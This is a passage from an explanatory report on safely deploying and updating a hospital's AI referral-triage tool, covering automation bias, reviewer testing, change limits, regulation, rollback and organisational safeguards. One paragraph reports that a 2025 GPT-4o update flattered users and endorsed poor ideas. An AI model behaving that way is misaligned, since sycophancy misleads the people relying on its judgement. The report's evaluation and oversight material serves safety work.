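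In 48 of the decisions, the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong. The doctors kept their own answer in 31 of these (64.6%). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported the AI, but in only eight of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign the doctors to convincing or unconvincing citations. Doctors already inclined to believe an answer may have judged its sources more generously. Still, the doctors gave up 17 correct answers that they had written down before seeing the AI's, so hiding the output at first may not be enough to protect a reviewer's judgement.

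Warnings have had better results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that warnings reduced the bias that 175 students picked up from an AI while classifying tissue samples for an invented disease. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate warning in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9.

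A traffic light of this kind depends on the other models detecting the error. If they all misread an unusual letter in the same way, the nurse would see a green light beside a wrong label. The hospital should test any such aid with errors the tool actually makes, because errors inserted by researchers may be easier for the other models to detect.

### Disagreeing is not the same as correcting

A high rate of staff overriding an AI does not necessarily prove that they are exercising independent judgement, as an experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some worked alone. Others received advice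 from either a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a generic one, which used both and favoured men and Germans.

The researchers told participants whether their AI was generic or fair and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate, but participants followed both equally often. Those working without AI tended to favour women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality.

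However, even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues attributed this to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a system's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants rejected some of the fair AI's recommendations to choose applicants who matched their own preferences. A high override rate would have looked like active oversight, even though some of those overrides reintroduced discrimination.

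In follow-up interviews, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. A hospital can provide both, for example by telling nurses to upgrade any letter that mentions certain symptoms, and later showing them which of their upgrades led to a diagnosis of urgent disease.

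### When review works

Human review can also remove most of a system's errors. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared AI services with radiologists who could see the AI's results when examining CT scans for bleeding in the brain. The AI missed 45 bleeds and the radiologists missed 12, so the radiologists caught at least 33 (73%) of the bleeds the AI missed. The AI also raised 293 false alarms, while the radiologists' reports contained four.

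These radiologists had the original scans, so they could look for bleeding that the AI had not marked. They were also better at the task than the AI, which fits the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found. A nurse who is worse than the tool at finding urgent letters, and has only a minute for each, works under much less favourable conditions.

*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* found a similar strength among specialists. When at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI about a fracture, they were right in 76 of 86 instances. This suggests that the hospital should take an objection seriously when several specialists raise it independently. The figure is not a catch rate, because it leaves out AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

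Reviewers are most useful when they make different mistakes from the system. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that, across more than 40,000 diagnoses of written cases, groups combining people and AI did better than either alone because their errors tended to cancel out. Those groups pooled separate opinions, which is different from asking a nurse to approve an answer already on the screen. The reviewer's attitude also matters. In one breast-screening experiment, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from AI than from a person.

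A low rate of harm can reflect an AI that makes few errors rather than reviewers who catch them. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer and lost accuracy as a result in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in only 120 observations, so it misled the pathologists in 10% of the observations where it could have. They may have accepted other wrong answers in cases they would also have misjudged alone. Even so, 10% is much lower than many other experiments have found. The hospital should ask its supplier for both figures, because only the rate among wrong AI answers can help it estimate what would happen with a tool that makes more errors.

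### Loss of skill

Staff who rely on a tool may become worse at working without it, and so less able to check it or take over when it is switched off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for finding polyps. After the tool was introduced, the date of an examination determined whether doctors could use it. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after.

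Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the result.

The study does not prove that the AI caused the decline. The two groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation, and adjusting for known differences may not remove all of their effect. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) points out that the study did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how many growths they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over decades, so doctors may instead have been less attentive on days without the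 AI. Either a loss of skill or a drop in attention would be a problem for a hospital that had to switch its tool off.

Suppose a year of checking the referral tool's labels instead of sorting letters raised the staff's own miss rate from 20% to 26%. If the hospital then withdrew the tool, staff would miss 520 urgent patients a year, compared with 400 before they had it. The hospital can watch for this by having each nurse sort a sample of letters without the tool every few months. Regular practice may also slow the decline, although the Polish doctors continued to perform colonoscopies without AI and still found fewer adenomas.

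### How to test the people and the tool together

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a procedure for measuring, before deployment, how AI affects the people who use it. The hospital can do this for the referral tool by planting errors in the nurses' normal work.

The test should use letters that the tool has misjudged, because errors that testers invent may be too obvious. The letters should be about patients whose urgent disease doctors have already diagnosed and treated. Staff should change names and dates so that nurses cannot recognise the letters, and remove each letter before it takes up an appointment. Nurses should know that the hospital runs such tests, but not which letters are tests.

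The rate of planted errors matters because people search differently when they expect to find something. In the trials in Pakistan and with the traffic lights, half of the altered sets of advice were wrong, while the nurse normally meets one wrong label in 490 letters. Copying the normal rate would make the test very slow. If the hospital planted two errors a day, one from each group, the nurse would meet about one wrong label in 140 letters. After 20 weeks, the hospital would have 100 test errors from each group. It could then plant fewer for a while to see whether the catch rate falls.

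If the check catches 20 of 100 errors from group B, the 95% interval for its catch rate is about 13% to 29%. It would then leave between 57 and 69 of that group's estimated 80 errors in place. The uncertainty is wider than this range because the figure of 80 is an estimate. At a catch rate of 20%, the tool could miss up to 100 urgent patients in group B, and the check would still leave no more than today's 80.

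The hospital should record more than the catch rate:

| Measure | How the hospital obtains it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate by group | Corrected errors divided by planted errors in each group | Whether group B really benefits from the check |
| Catch rate by workload | The same figure for quiet days, busy days and the end of shifts | How many letters one nurse can safely check |
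| Incorrect overrides | Routine letters that nurses upgrade without good reason | Whether nurses catch errors only by upgrading too much |
| Time per letter | Screen records, compared with the time that managers planned | Whether nurses read the letters or just click through them |
| Doubts without a correction | Short interviews after the hospital reveals the planted errors | Whether nurses lack the authority or information to act |

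This list must include incorrect overrides because a nurse who upgraded every letter would have a catch rate of 100% but make the urgent queue useless. Managers could encourage this behaviour by using the results to discipline individual nurses. They should instead use the results to decide how many letters each nurse checks, what information appears on the screen and whether to count the check as reducing risk in the risk calculation.

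Staff's ability to supervise and stop the tool needs its own tests. In a stop drill, the hospital simulates a fault in a copy of the system, for example by marking every letter from one medical practice as routine. It measures how long staff take to notice the fault, reach someone with the authority to stop the tool, switch it off and return to sorting by hand. The drill should sometimes take place at night or when the usual manager is on holiday.

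Staff must also find and recheck the letters that the tool sorted after the fault began. The hospital receives about 400 letters per working day, so a fault that lasts three working days leaves about 1,200 letters to reread while new ones keep arriving. If the hospital no longer has enough trained staff to do this, stopping the tool may leave patients waiting for someone to read their letters instead of waiting in the wrong queue.

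## Limit how far the system may change after approval

The referral tool's measured sensitivity and the nurses' catch rate apply only to the version that the hospital tested. If the manufacturer updates the tool, the new version may miss different letters, and nurses may find its mistakes harder to spot. The hospital therefore needs a change limit, which sets how far the tool may depart from the approved version before someone must stop it, restore the old version or approve the new one.

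### What a change does to earlier test results

A fixed model keeps the same parameters, the numbers it learned in training, until someone replaces it. The model in use is therefore still the one that was tested, but its accuracy can still fall if doctors start writing their letters differently.

With planned retraining, the manufacturer trains a new version at intervals, perhaps every six months, and tests it before release. Good results from one version are a reason to expect good results from the next, because the developers use the same method and mostly the same data. But each version is a different model, so somebody still has to measure its results.

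Continuous learning causes more problems because the tool alters its own parameters as letters arrive, so Friday's version may differ from the one the hospital tested on Monday. The 20-week test of the nurses' catch rate would end long after the tool had changed from the version used at the start. Test results can then show only that the learning process has worked so far. The hospital can instead let the tool learn in the background while a saved copy that has passed its tests handles patients' letters. A hospital that cannot test a changing model should insist on this arrangement, which in practice turns continuous learning into frequent planned retraining.

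### What to limit

A manufacturer could limit how far the parameters may move from those of the baseline model. Software can enforce such a limit at every update without using anyone's diagnosis, but the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor guide to how differently the models behave. A small shift in the threshold between urgent and routine could relabel hundreds of letters. Reordering the units inside a neural network could change thousands of parameters without changing any labels.

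A limit on outputs caps the number of letters that two versions may label differently. The hospital can measure this in a day by running both versions on the same letters. But the count treats corrections and new mistakes alike, and a limit that sounds strict can be very loose. A 1% limit would allow 1,000 changed labels a year. The tool correctly marks only 1,800 letters a year as urgent, so a new version could fail to mark more than half of them and stay within the limit.

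A limit on measured performance, such as a maximum fall in sensitivity, addresses the error that harms patients. It takes longer to apply because the hospital must first find out which patients had urgent disease. The hospital can use the number of changed labels as an early warning, and measured performance to decide whether to release the new version.

The performance limit has to apply to each group separately. Suppose an update raises sensitivity from 92.5% to 95% in group A and lowers it from 80% to 70% in group B. The number of urgent patients the tool misses would fall from 120 to 80 in group A and rise from 80 to 120 in group B. The total would stay at 200, so a limit on overall sensitivity would not detect the 50% increase in group B's misses.

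False alarms need a limit too, so that a developer cannot trade them for sensitivity.

### How small losses add up

Suppose the manufacturer compares each new version only with the last one and accepts a loss of up to one percentage point in overall sensitivity. If five updates in a row each lose exactly one point, they all pass, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The number of urgent patients the tool misses each year, before the nurse's check, rises from 200 to 300.

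The hospital prevents this by fixing the baseline. No version may fall more than one point below the approved sensitivity in either group, however many updates have come between:

| | Urgent referrals | Misses at approval | Most misses within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,600 | 120 | 136 |
| Group B | 400 | 80 | 84 |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 | 220 |

At the limit, the tool alone would miss four more urgent patients in group B than staff do today. The hospital can allow that margin only while the nurse's check works for that group.

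Drug researchers call this kind of gradual decline "bio-creep". It can occur when developers only have to show that each new drug is not much worse than the one before. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for software. They compared several rules for approving updates, using a margin of five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity.

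In one simulation, each proposed version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures took turns to decline. In another, the proposed versions improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better. Sensitivity at the end was:

| Rule for approving a new version | Versions slowly decline | Versions rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Compare it with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
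| Compare it with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare it with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing each candidate only with the last version lost about seven points in the first simulation. Using the first version as a fixed baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation, where the first version was poor. Later versions were much better, but the rule then allowed the manufacturer to lose most of that improvement, because almost any candidate was acceptable compared with the first version. Comparing each candidate with every approved version, while limiting the expected number of wrong approvals, worked well in both simulations.

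The referral tool should therefore have to stay within one point of the fixed baseline in each group and not be clearly worse than the version it replaces.

These simulations mostly assumed that patients and data stay the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the earlier protection against bio-creep controls the error rate only under that assumption. When Feng, Emerson and Simon let the ranking of versions reverse repeatedly over time, a version that looked better on last month's data was often worse by the time it was in use. The strict rule averaged 68.7% sensitivity, compared with 71.2% for a model that was never updated.

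A one-point limit is also hard to test. If the manufacturer tried a new version on a fresh sample of urgent letters from group B, it would need about 12,500 of them to give an equally good version an 80% chance of passing, even if it knew the baseline's sensitivity exactly. Running both versions on the same letters takes far fewer, because only the letters on which they disagree affect the comparison. The number is roughly:

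n = 7.84 × d / m²

Here d is the share of urgent letters on which the versions disagree and m is the margin. If the versions disagree on 4% of urgent letters and the margin is one percentage point, n is about 3,100, which is nearly eight years of urgent group B letters from one hospital. Unless the manufacturer can pool letters from several hospitals, the result would stay unclear and the old version would remain in use.

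### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer in the United States normally needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 gave the FDA explicit power to authorise planned changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the three parts of a plan. The FDA reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025 with the same three parts, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that breaks an authorised plan may be selling its device illegally.

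The first part, the description of modifications, lists each change the manufacturer intends to make. The FDA recommends keeping the list to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. They may include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or extending the device's use to a particular group within the population it already covers. The device must keep its intended use. The manufacturer should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether the changes will install automatically, and whether every customer will get the same version.

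If the referral tool adapts to each hospital's letters, two hospitals with the same product soon have different models, and a good result at one is weak evidence of how the tool performs at the other. The FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on them.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the system, test it and release the new version for each change. In the December 2024 text, the FDA recommends testing a modified device against both the original and the last modified version, an approach the bio-creep simulations support. The manufacturer has to set its acceptance criteria beforehand. If a version fails because of the change itself, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

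One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that warns intensive care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms while keeping sensitivity within a fixed margin of the original device's. If a retrained version achieves this, the manufacturer can release it to hospitals without a new application. In a second scenario, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it begins. The plan contained no method for testing predictions, so the manufacturer would have to apply again before advertising the new ability.

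The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks and compares the modified device with the unmodified one. It also considers how the changes affect one another and must describe their cumulative impact. For the referral tool, retraining on new letters and accepting scanned letters might each be harmless alone, but together they could reduce sensitivity if the scanner garbles words that the retrained model depends on.

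The plan can still set a limit that is too loose. The FDA gives no general figure for how much performance may fall, and a manufacturer might propose a margin of five points when the hospital would tolerate only one. The agency asks which high-risk groups the manufacturer will evaluate, but a buyer has to check whether each group has its own limit. The agency also asks whether customers will be able to decline an update, but doesn't recommend giving them that option. A hospital that wants this right needs the contract to include it, along with the version number of the running model and the limits in the authorised plan.

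American law guards against another route to bio-creep. Makers bring many devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change control plan, makers must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan. But once the FDA has separately cleared a modified version, makers can use that version as the comparison for new devices. Performance could therefore still fall a little with each clearance in a long chain.

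### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that has already passed a conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, needs a new one after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn in use, a change to the system or its performance does not count as substantial if the provider specified it at the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation.

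A provider that retrains its model twice a year can also avoid a new assessment if it planned the retraining in the initial one. The exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn, but Article 3 defines a substantial modification as one that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment.

Unlike the FDA, the Act does not specify which earlier version the provider must compare the changed system with. A provider could also describe its future changes so broadly that almost any retraining would fit. The assessment is therefore only as strict as the limits the provider writes into its documents, so a hospital should ask to see those limits.

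Article 15(4) addresses a danger specific to systems that learn from their own results. In the example, 160 urgent letters a year are still labelled "routine" after the nurse's check. If the manufacturer trains the next version on the hospital's final labels, those letters become examples of routine letters. They make up 8% of the year's urgent cases and are already the hardest for the tool to classify. The next version may miss more such letters, which would add more wrong labels to the training data for the version after it.

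The Act calls this a feedback loop. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must take measures against any loops that occur. Lawmakers removed "as far as possible" from Article 9 but kept it here, where it is just as unclear how far providers must go. For the referral tool, a sensible measure would be to train only on letters for which doctors have since confirmed or ruled out urgent disease. This would delay each update by some months and still leave out patients who never came back.

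### AEGIS, a procedure for approving updates

The FDA and the EU leave manufacturers to work out how to decide on each new version. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, March 2026) describes a procedure that software can follow at every update to determine separately whether the new version is fit for release and whether the version already in use is still safe.

The procedure divides the data into three sets. Developers build the model on a training set and test every version on the same fixed test set, which they never use for training. The drifting set contains data from the newest batch of patients. Developers first use it to check whether the data have changed and how well the released version performs on them, then add it to the training set for the next update.

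Afdideh and colleagues tried the procedure on a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Their fixed test set held 4,067 patients, and the first version they approved detected 72.3% of the cases in it. For each new version, the software checks these conditions in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. If sensitivity on the fixed test set is below 65%, reject the version.
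2. If sensitivity is below 66%, specificity is below 60%, or sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below that of the first approved version, send it to clinicians for review.
3. If between 30% and 70% of the monitored features have shifted in the new data, or there is a concern about fairness or explanation, approve it on condition of closer monitoring.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the version already in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest batch falls below 65%, if it does clearly worse there than on the fixed test set, or if more than 90% of the features have shifted. Keeping this alarm separate from the decision to accept an update is the best idea in the design. The change in the data that spoiled an update may also have made the old version dangerous, and a hospital that rejects the update may not realise this.

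The researchers then ran 11 iterations, numbered from 0 to 10. They used ordinary data up to iteration 5 and disturbed the data in most of the later ones:

| Iteration | New data | Sensitivity on the fixed test set | Decision on the new version | Alarm for the released version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Patients from one hospital | 72.3%–75.3% | Approve | No |
| 6 | Half the patients from another hospital | 80.9% | Approve with conditions | No |
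| 7 | Patients from the first hospital | 70.2% | Clinical review | No |
| 8 | 100 records with extreme distortions | 69.7% | Approve | Yes |
| 9 | Patients from the first hospital | 82.4% | Approve | No |
| 10 | 25,000 records with many false labels | 42.8% | Reject | Yes |

At iteration 10, the researchers reversed 80% of the positive labels and 30% of the negative ones, and added noise to every feature. The new version's sensitivity fell far below the 65% minimum, so the software rejected it. The software also raised the alarm because the released version failed on the same corrupted batch. In a hospital, staff would then have to return to working by hand unless an older version passed.

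Under the procedure's own rule, iteration 8 should have gone to clinicians, because its sensitivity of 69.7% was 2.6 points below that of the first approved version and the tolerance was 1.5. The previous version did go to them, with a slightly higher sensitivity of 70.2%. Yet Afdideh and colleagues report that iteration 8 passed every check. Anyone who adopts the procedure should first test it on invented results for which they know the correct decision.

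The rules also have gaps. Under the published thresholds, a shift in 80% of the features is too large for conditional approval but too small to trigger the alarm. At iteration 9, the software approved an update with a false-alarm rate of 14.4%, more than twice the first version's 6.7%, because specificity was still above the required minimum. A similar rise in the referral tool would add thousands of routine patients a year to the urgent queue.

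The simulation shows that the procedure can reach each of its decisions, but not how often those decisions would be right in a hospital, because the researchers designed the disturbances to trigger them. They describe the thresholds as illustrative and did not test the effect on patients. The sepsis model also used measurements from each patient's whole stay in intensive care, but a useful warning has to come before the sepsis does. The software received every patient's correct diagnosis immediately, whereas a hospital sorting referrals might wait months to learn that a new version had missed someone.

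### Using the same test set again and again

AEGIS depends on testing every version on the same patients, which makes the results easy to compare. But developers can gradually fit the model to those patients, even without cheating or looking at the data. If they keep the changes that raise the score and drop those that lower it, some of the changes they keep will have raised it only by luck.

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated an extreme case in which the first model was already the best possible, so no change could improve it. The developer proposed 50 changes, tested each on the same 100 cases and built on whatever passed. Each test had a 10% chance of wrongly passing a bad change. By the end, there was a 75% chance that the developer had approved at least one inferior version. The tests indicated that the model's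 ability to rank patients had improved by at least 0.02 on a scale from 0.5 to 1, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average. Four of the researchers were FDA scientists, but they were not writing on the agency's behalf.

The first remedy is to tell developers only whether a version passed. A detailed score gives them much more to fit the next version to. The second is to set one limit on the chance of any wrong approval and divide it among all the tests. Even a pass-or-fail answer can influence what the developer tries next, so one first version leads to two possible second versions, four possible third versions and so on. The number of possible versions after T tests is:

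2ᵀ − 1

With 15 tests, this comes to 32,767. Dividing a 10% chance of error equally among them would make each test so strict that few good updates could pass. The researchers therefore reused part of the error allowance each time a version passed, and accounted for how similar the versions were. In a second simulation, with 800 test cases and up to 15 tests, their best method kept to the same limit on errors and approved 5.5 updates on average, compared with two under equal division.

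For the referral tool, someone outside the development team should hold the test letters and report only pass or fail for each group. That person should also replace some of the letters every year, because a fixed set gradually stops resembling the letters doctors write. Whenever the set changes, they must also test the baseline model on it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a lower score came from a worse model or harder letters.

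### Changes by an outside supplier

A manufacturer may build its product on another company's language model. The product sends each letter to the supplier's computers and receives an answer, so the supplier can change the model without changing the manufacturer's software. A promise by the manufacturer not to retrain anything would not protect anyone from those changes.

Such changes can be large. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether the same numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, while the older GPT-3.5 improved. Both models are now obsolete, and prime numbers have little to do with referrals, but the product name customers used stayed the same throughout.

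The manufacturer should require the supplier to keep a named version of the model unchanged, and to give enough notice before withdrawing it for the manufacturer to test a replacement. In the example, measuring the nurses' catch rate alone took 20 weeks, so with 30 days' notice the hospital would have to use an untested model or none. If the supplier will not agree to this, the manufacturer can run a model on its own computers, or the hospital can keep enough trained staff to sort letters by hand while a replacement is tested.

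Even a company that controls its own model can release a bad update. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and users soon noticed that it flattered them and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI began restoring the previous version within days. It later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had done well in standard tests and that users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the other results were good. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured flattery.

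A change limit covers only what someone has thought to measure, so it could not have stopped that update unless it covered flattery. The hospital can reduce this weakness by having a few experienced nurses read several hundred letters alongside the new version's labels before release. If they think something is wrong, the release should wait until the manufacturer has looked into it, even if every figure is within its limit. OpenAI's users noticed the fault within days because they could see the flattery, but a patient in the wrong queue sees only a letter giving a date and would probably not notice the error.

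### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o. The FDA's guidance includes rollback only as a question to manufacturers about whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable".

For the referral tool, the manufacturer should keep the baseline model and the last approved version ready to run, along with the settings and software they depend on. A saved model is useless if the hospital's booking system has changed and can no longer read its output. A system that learns continuously needs copies saved at regular intervals so that there is an earlier version to restore. The hospital should practise switching back to an earlier version as part of its stop drills, and name the person who can order the switch without the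 manufacturer's agreement.

The older version also has to pass a test on recent letters before patients depend on it again, because a version that worked well two years ago may work poorly now. Staff would still have to recheck the letters that the faulty version had sorted, as they would after any fault.

### When the baseline is poor or out of date

Critics argue that hard limits favour whichever version the hospital approved first. A manufacturer with a better model may keep selling the old one because testing an update is slow and expensive, and patients go without the improvement in the meantime.

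There is good evidence that models can get worse when nobody updates them. Davis, Lasko and colleagues trained seven models to predict acute kidney injury, using patients admitted to American veterans' hospitals in 2003, and tested them on the next nine years of admissions (*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, 2017). All seven came to overestimate the risk, although they still ranked patients about as well as before. The error grew over the years in the regression models but stayed small in the machine learning ones. Vela, Sharp and colleagues examined 32 datasets from four industries and found that performance declined over time in 91% of the model and dataset combinations they tried (*Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, 2022).

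Freezing a model also prevents improvements that later data could make possible. In one of Feng, Emerson and Simon's simulations, developers retrained a model as patient data accumulated. Under every rule that allowed updates, the model ended with a sensitivity of at least 95%, compared with 57% for the model that was never updated. The simulation exaggerates the loss for most products because its first version was trained on only 20 patients, but a hospital that approves a tool trained on few letters from group B faces a milder version of the same problem.

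A fixed test set can also hold back improvement. Afdideh and colleagues tried AEGIS on a model that outlines brain tumours, and scored from 0 to 1 how well its outlines overlapped with those drawn by experts. The fixed test set contained only scans taken after treatment. When the researchers began adding scans from before surgery, the score on the newest batches rose from 0.89 to 0.93, but the score on the fixed test set fell from 0.74 to about 0.70. AEGIS rejected five versions in a row. That was correct if the hospital mainly sees patients after treatment, but if it now mostly sees patients before surgery, the rule may have withheld a better model from them. The newer scans may also have been easier to outline, so the results do not show whether the rejected versions were better for those patients.

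These problems don't justify dropping the limit, because it restricts losses and still allows any amount of improvement. A version that detects 95% of urgent cases in group A and 85% in group B passes easily. The hospital's difficulties come from updates whose benefits are real but too small to prove, and from a baseline that nobody has reconsidered for years.

The hospital can set an expiry date for the baseline so that it doesn't become outdated. Feng, Emerson and Simon suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years, with automatic rules for the updates in between. At each review, the hospital tests the baseline and the current version on recent letters from both groups. If the current version is better, it can become the new baseline, so that later updates cannot lose the improvement. The hospital should not lower the baseline in the same way. If even the approved model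 now falls below 91.5% in group A or 79% in group B, the tool no longer meets the standard the hospital agreed to, and loosening the limit would only hide this. The hospital should then stop using the tool or repeat the whole approval, comparing the tool with present practice.

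## Give credit only to organisational safeguards that work

A hospital that has to stop the referral tool at night needs a manager with the power to switch it off and enough trained staff to sort letters by hand. Both are organisational safeguards, meaning procedures, roles or resources outside the model that prevent, detect or repair its errors. A hospital can write such safeguards into a policy without providing them, so it should lower its risk estimate only for those it can show to work.

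### The order of preference

The hospital can also choose its safeguards in the order manufacturers use for controls, starting with design, then protective measures, then information and training. Safeguards earlier in the order depend less on somebody doing the right thing at the time. A design change still works when the nurse is tired, but a warning helps only if people have read it, remember it and have time to act on it.

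| Safeguard | At the hospital | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Second reading | A nurse reads every letter that the tool marks as routine | Protective measure |
| Patient callback | A nurse phones patients who have waited four weeks | Protective measure |
| Appeal | A patient or family doctor asks staff to look again | Protective measure, but only for people who suspect an error |
| Incident reporting | Staff tell a safety team about wrong labels | Information, until someone acts on it |
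| Staffing limit | Each nurse checks a limited number of letters a day | Design if software enforces it, information if a handbook states it |
| Authority to suspend | A named manager can switch the tool off | Protective measure |
| Fallback service | Trained staff can sort letters by hand | Protective measure, or design if they always handle the riskiest letters |

How much credit a safeguard deserves can depend on how the hospital builds it. If a handbook limits each nurse to 250 letters a day, a manager who is short of staff can ignore the limit. If the software stops issuing "routine" labels once the nurses have reached the limit, the remaining letters wait until the next morning. That delay is a new risk, but waiting one night usually does much less harm than spending months in the wrong queue.

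Some measures protect only the hospital. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lists four ways to treat a risk: avoid it, limit it, accept it, or transfer it to a third party. A contract that makes the manufacturer pay compensation transfers financial risk and may make sense for the hospital, but it should get no credit here because it doesn't change the patient's chance of a missed cancer.

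### Five tests for credit

Before giving a safeguard credit, the hospital should check whether it runs by default, whether it has staff and a budget, whether anyone has tried it, whether it could fail for the same reason as the model, and whether it reaches every group.

A callback runs by default if the booking system puts every patient who has waited four weeks on a nurse's list. If patients have to ask for the call, the nurse will mostly reach people who already suspect a mistake. Most appeals don't run by default either, because people have to request them.

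About 98,000 patients a year join the routine queue. If all of them are still waiting after four weeks and each call takes five minutes, the hospital needs to budget for about 8,200 hours of calls a year, or nearly five full-time nurses. If it has assigned one nurse to the job, it does not have the safeguard it describes.

Trying the callback on 50 patients would show how many phone numbers are wrong and how many people don't answer. The hospital should repeat such trials because, according to the toolkit, safeguards can become less effective over time. Incident reporting needs a trial too. Few reports may mean few errors, or that staff are too afraid or too busy to report them. A manager can submit a test report and see whether anyone investigates.

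Phoning only the patients in the routine queue whom the tool scores highest would fail the fourth test, though the shortage of nurses may tempt managers to do this. The patients who most need the call are those whose letters the tool has misjudged, and it may rank many of them near the bottom. Random selection would at least give them the same chance of a call as everyone else.

The last test is whether the safeguard works for both groups. Calls made in one language during office hours will miss many people who need an interpreter or can't answer the phone at work. Even a safeguard that passes every test should get credit only for the effect the hospital has measured in each group.

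### When safeguards fail together

In a common-cause failure, one fault disables several safeguards at once. Suppose a hospital phones patients in the routine queue and also writes to their family doctors, and each safeguard misses 100 of every 1,000 patients. If the failures are independent, both miss:

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 10 patients

Now suppose that both safeguards use the same contact list, and 20 patients never got onto it. Both safeguards miss those 20. Each also misses 80 of the other 980 for unrelated reasons, so the number of patients whom both miss is about:

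20 + 80 × (80 / 980) = 27

| Safeguards in place | Patients missed if failures are independent | Patients missed if all use the incomplete list |
|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 100 |
| Two | 10 | 27 |
| Three | 1 | 21 |

The hospital can't get below 20 by adding more safeguards that depend on that list. It would do better to compare the list with the incoming letters every week and add anyone who is missing. It should also check who the 20 are, because they may nearly all belong to group B.

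Backups have failed alongside the systems they were meant to protect, and a backup that nobody tests can stay broken for as long as the system does. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), list a fault in England's national breast screening system that affected 122,000 women, and attribute it to incompatible systems and the failure of the "failsafe system". Those failures may not have had a single cause, but it took nine years for anyone to discover or act on the fault.

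### What the manufacturer and the hospital must each do

Many safeguards appear in the manufacturer's risk file but depend on the hospital's staff. The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two clinical risk management standards, DCB0129 for manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 for the organisations that use it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2, both from 2018.

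| | Manufacturer, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Those from the product's design and development | Those from using it in this hospital, including updates and eventual removal |
| Person responsible for the assessment | A clinical safety officer | A clinical safety officer |
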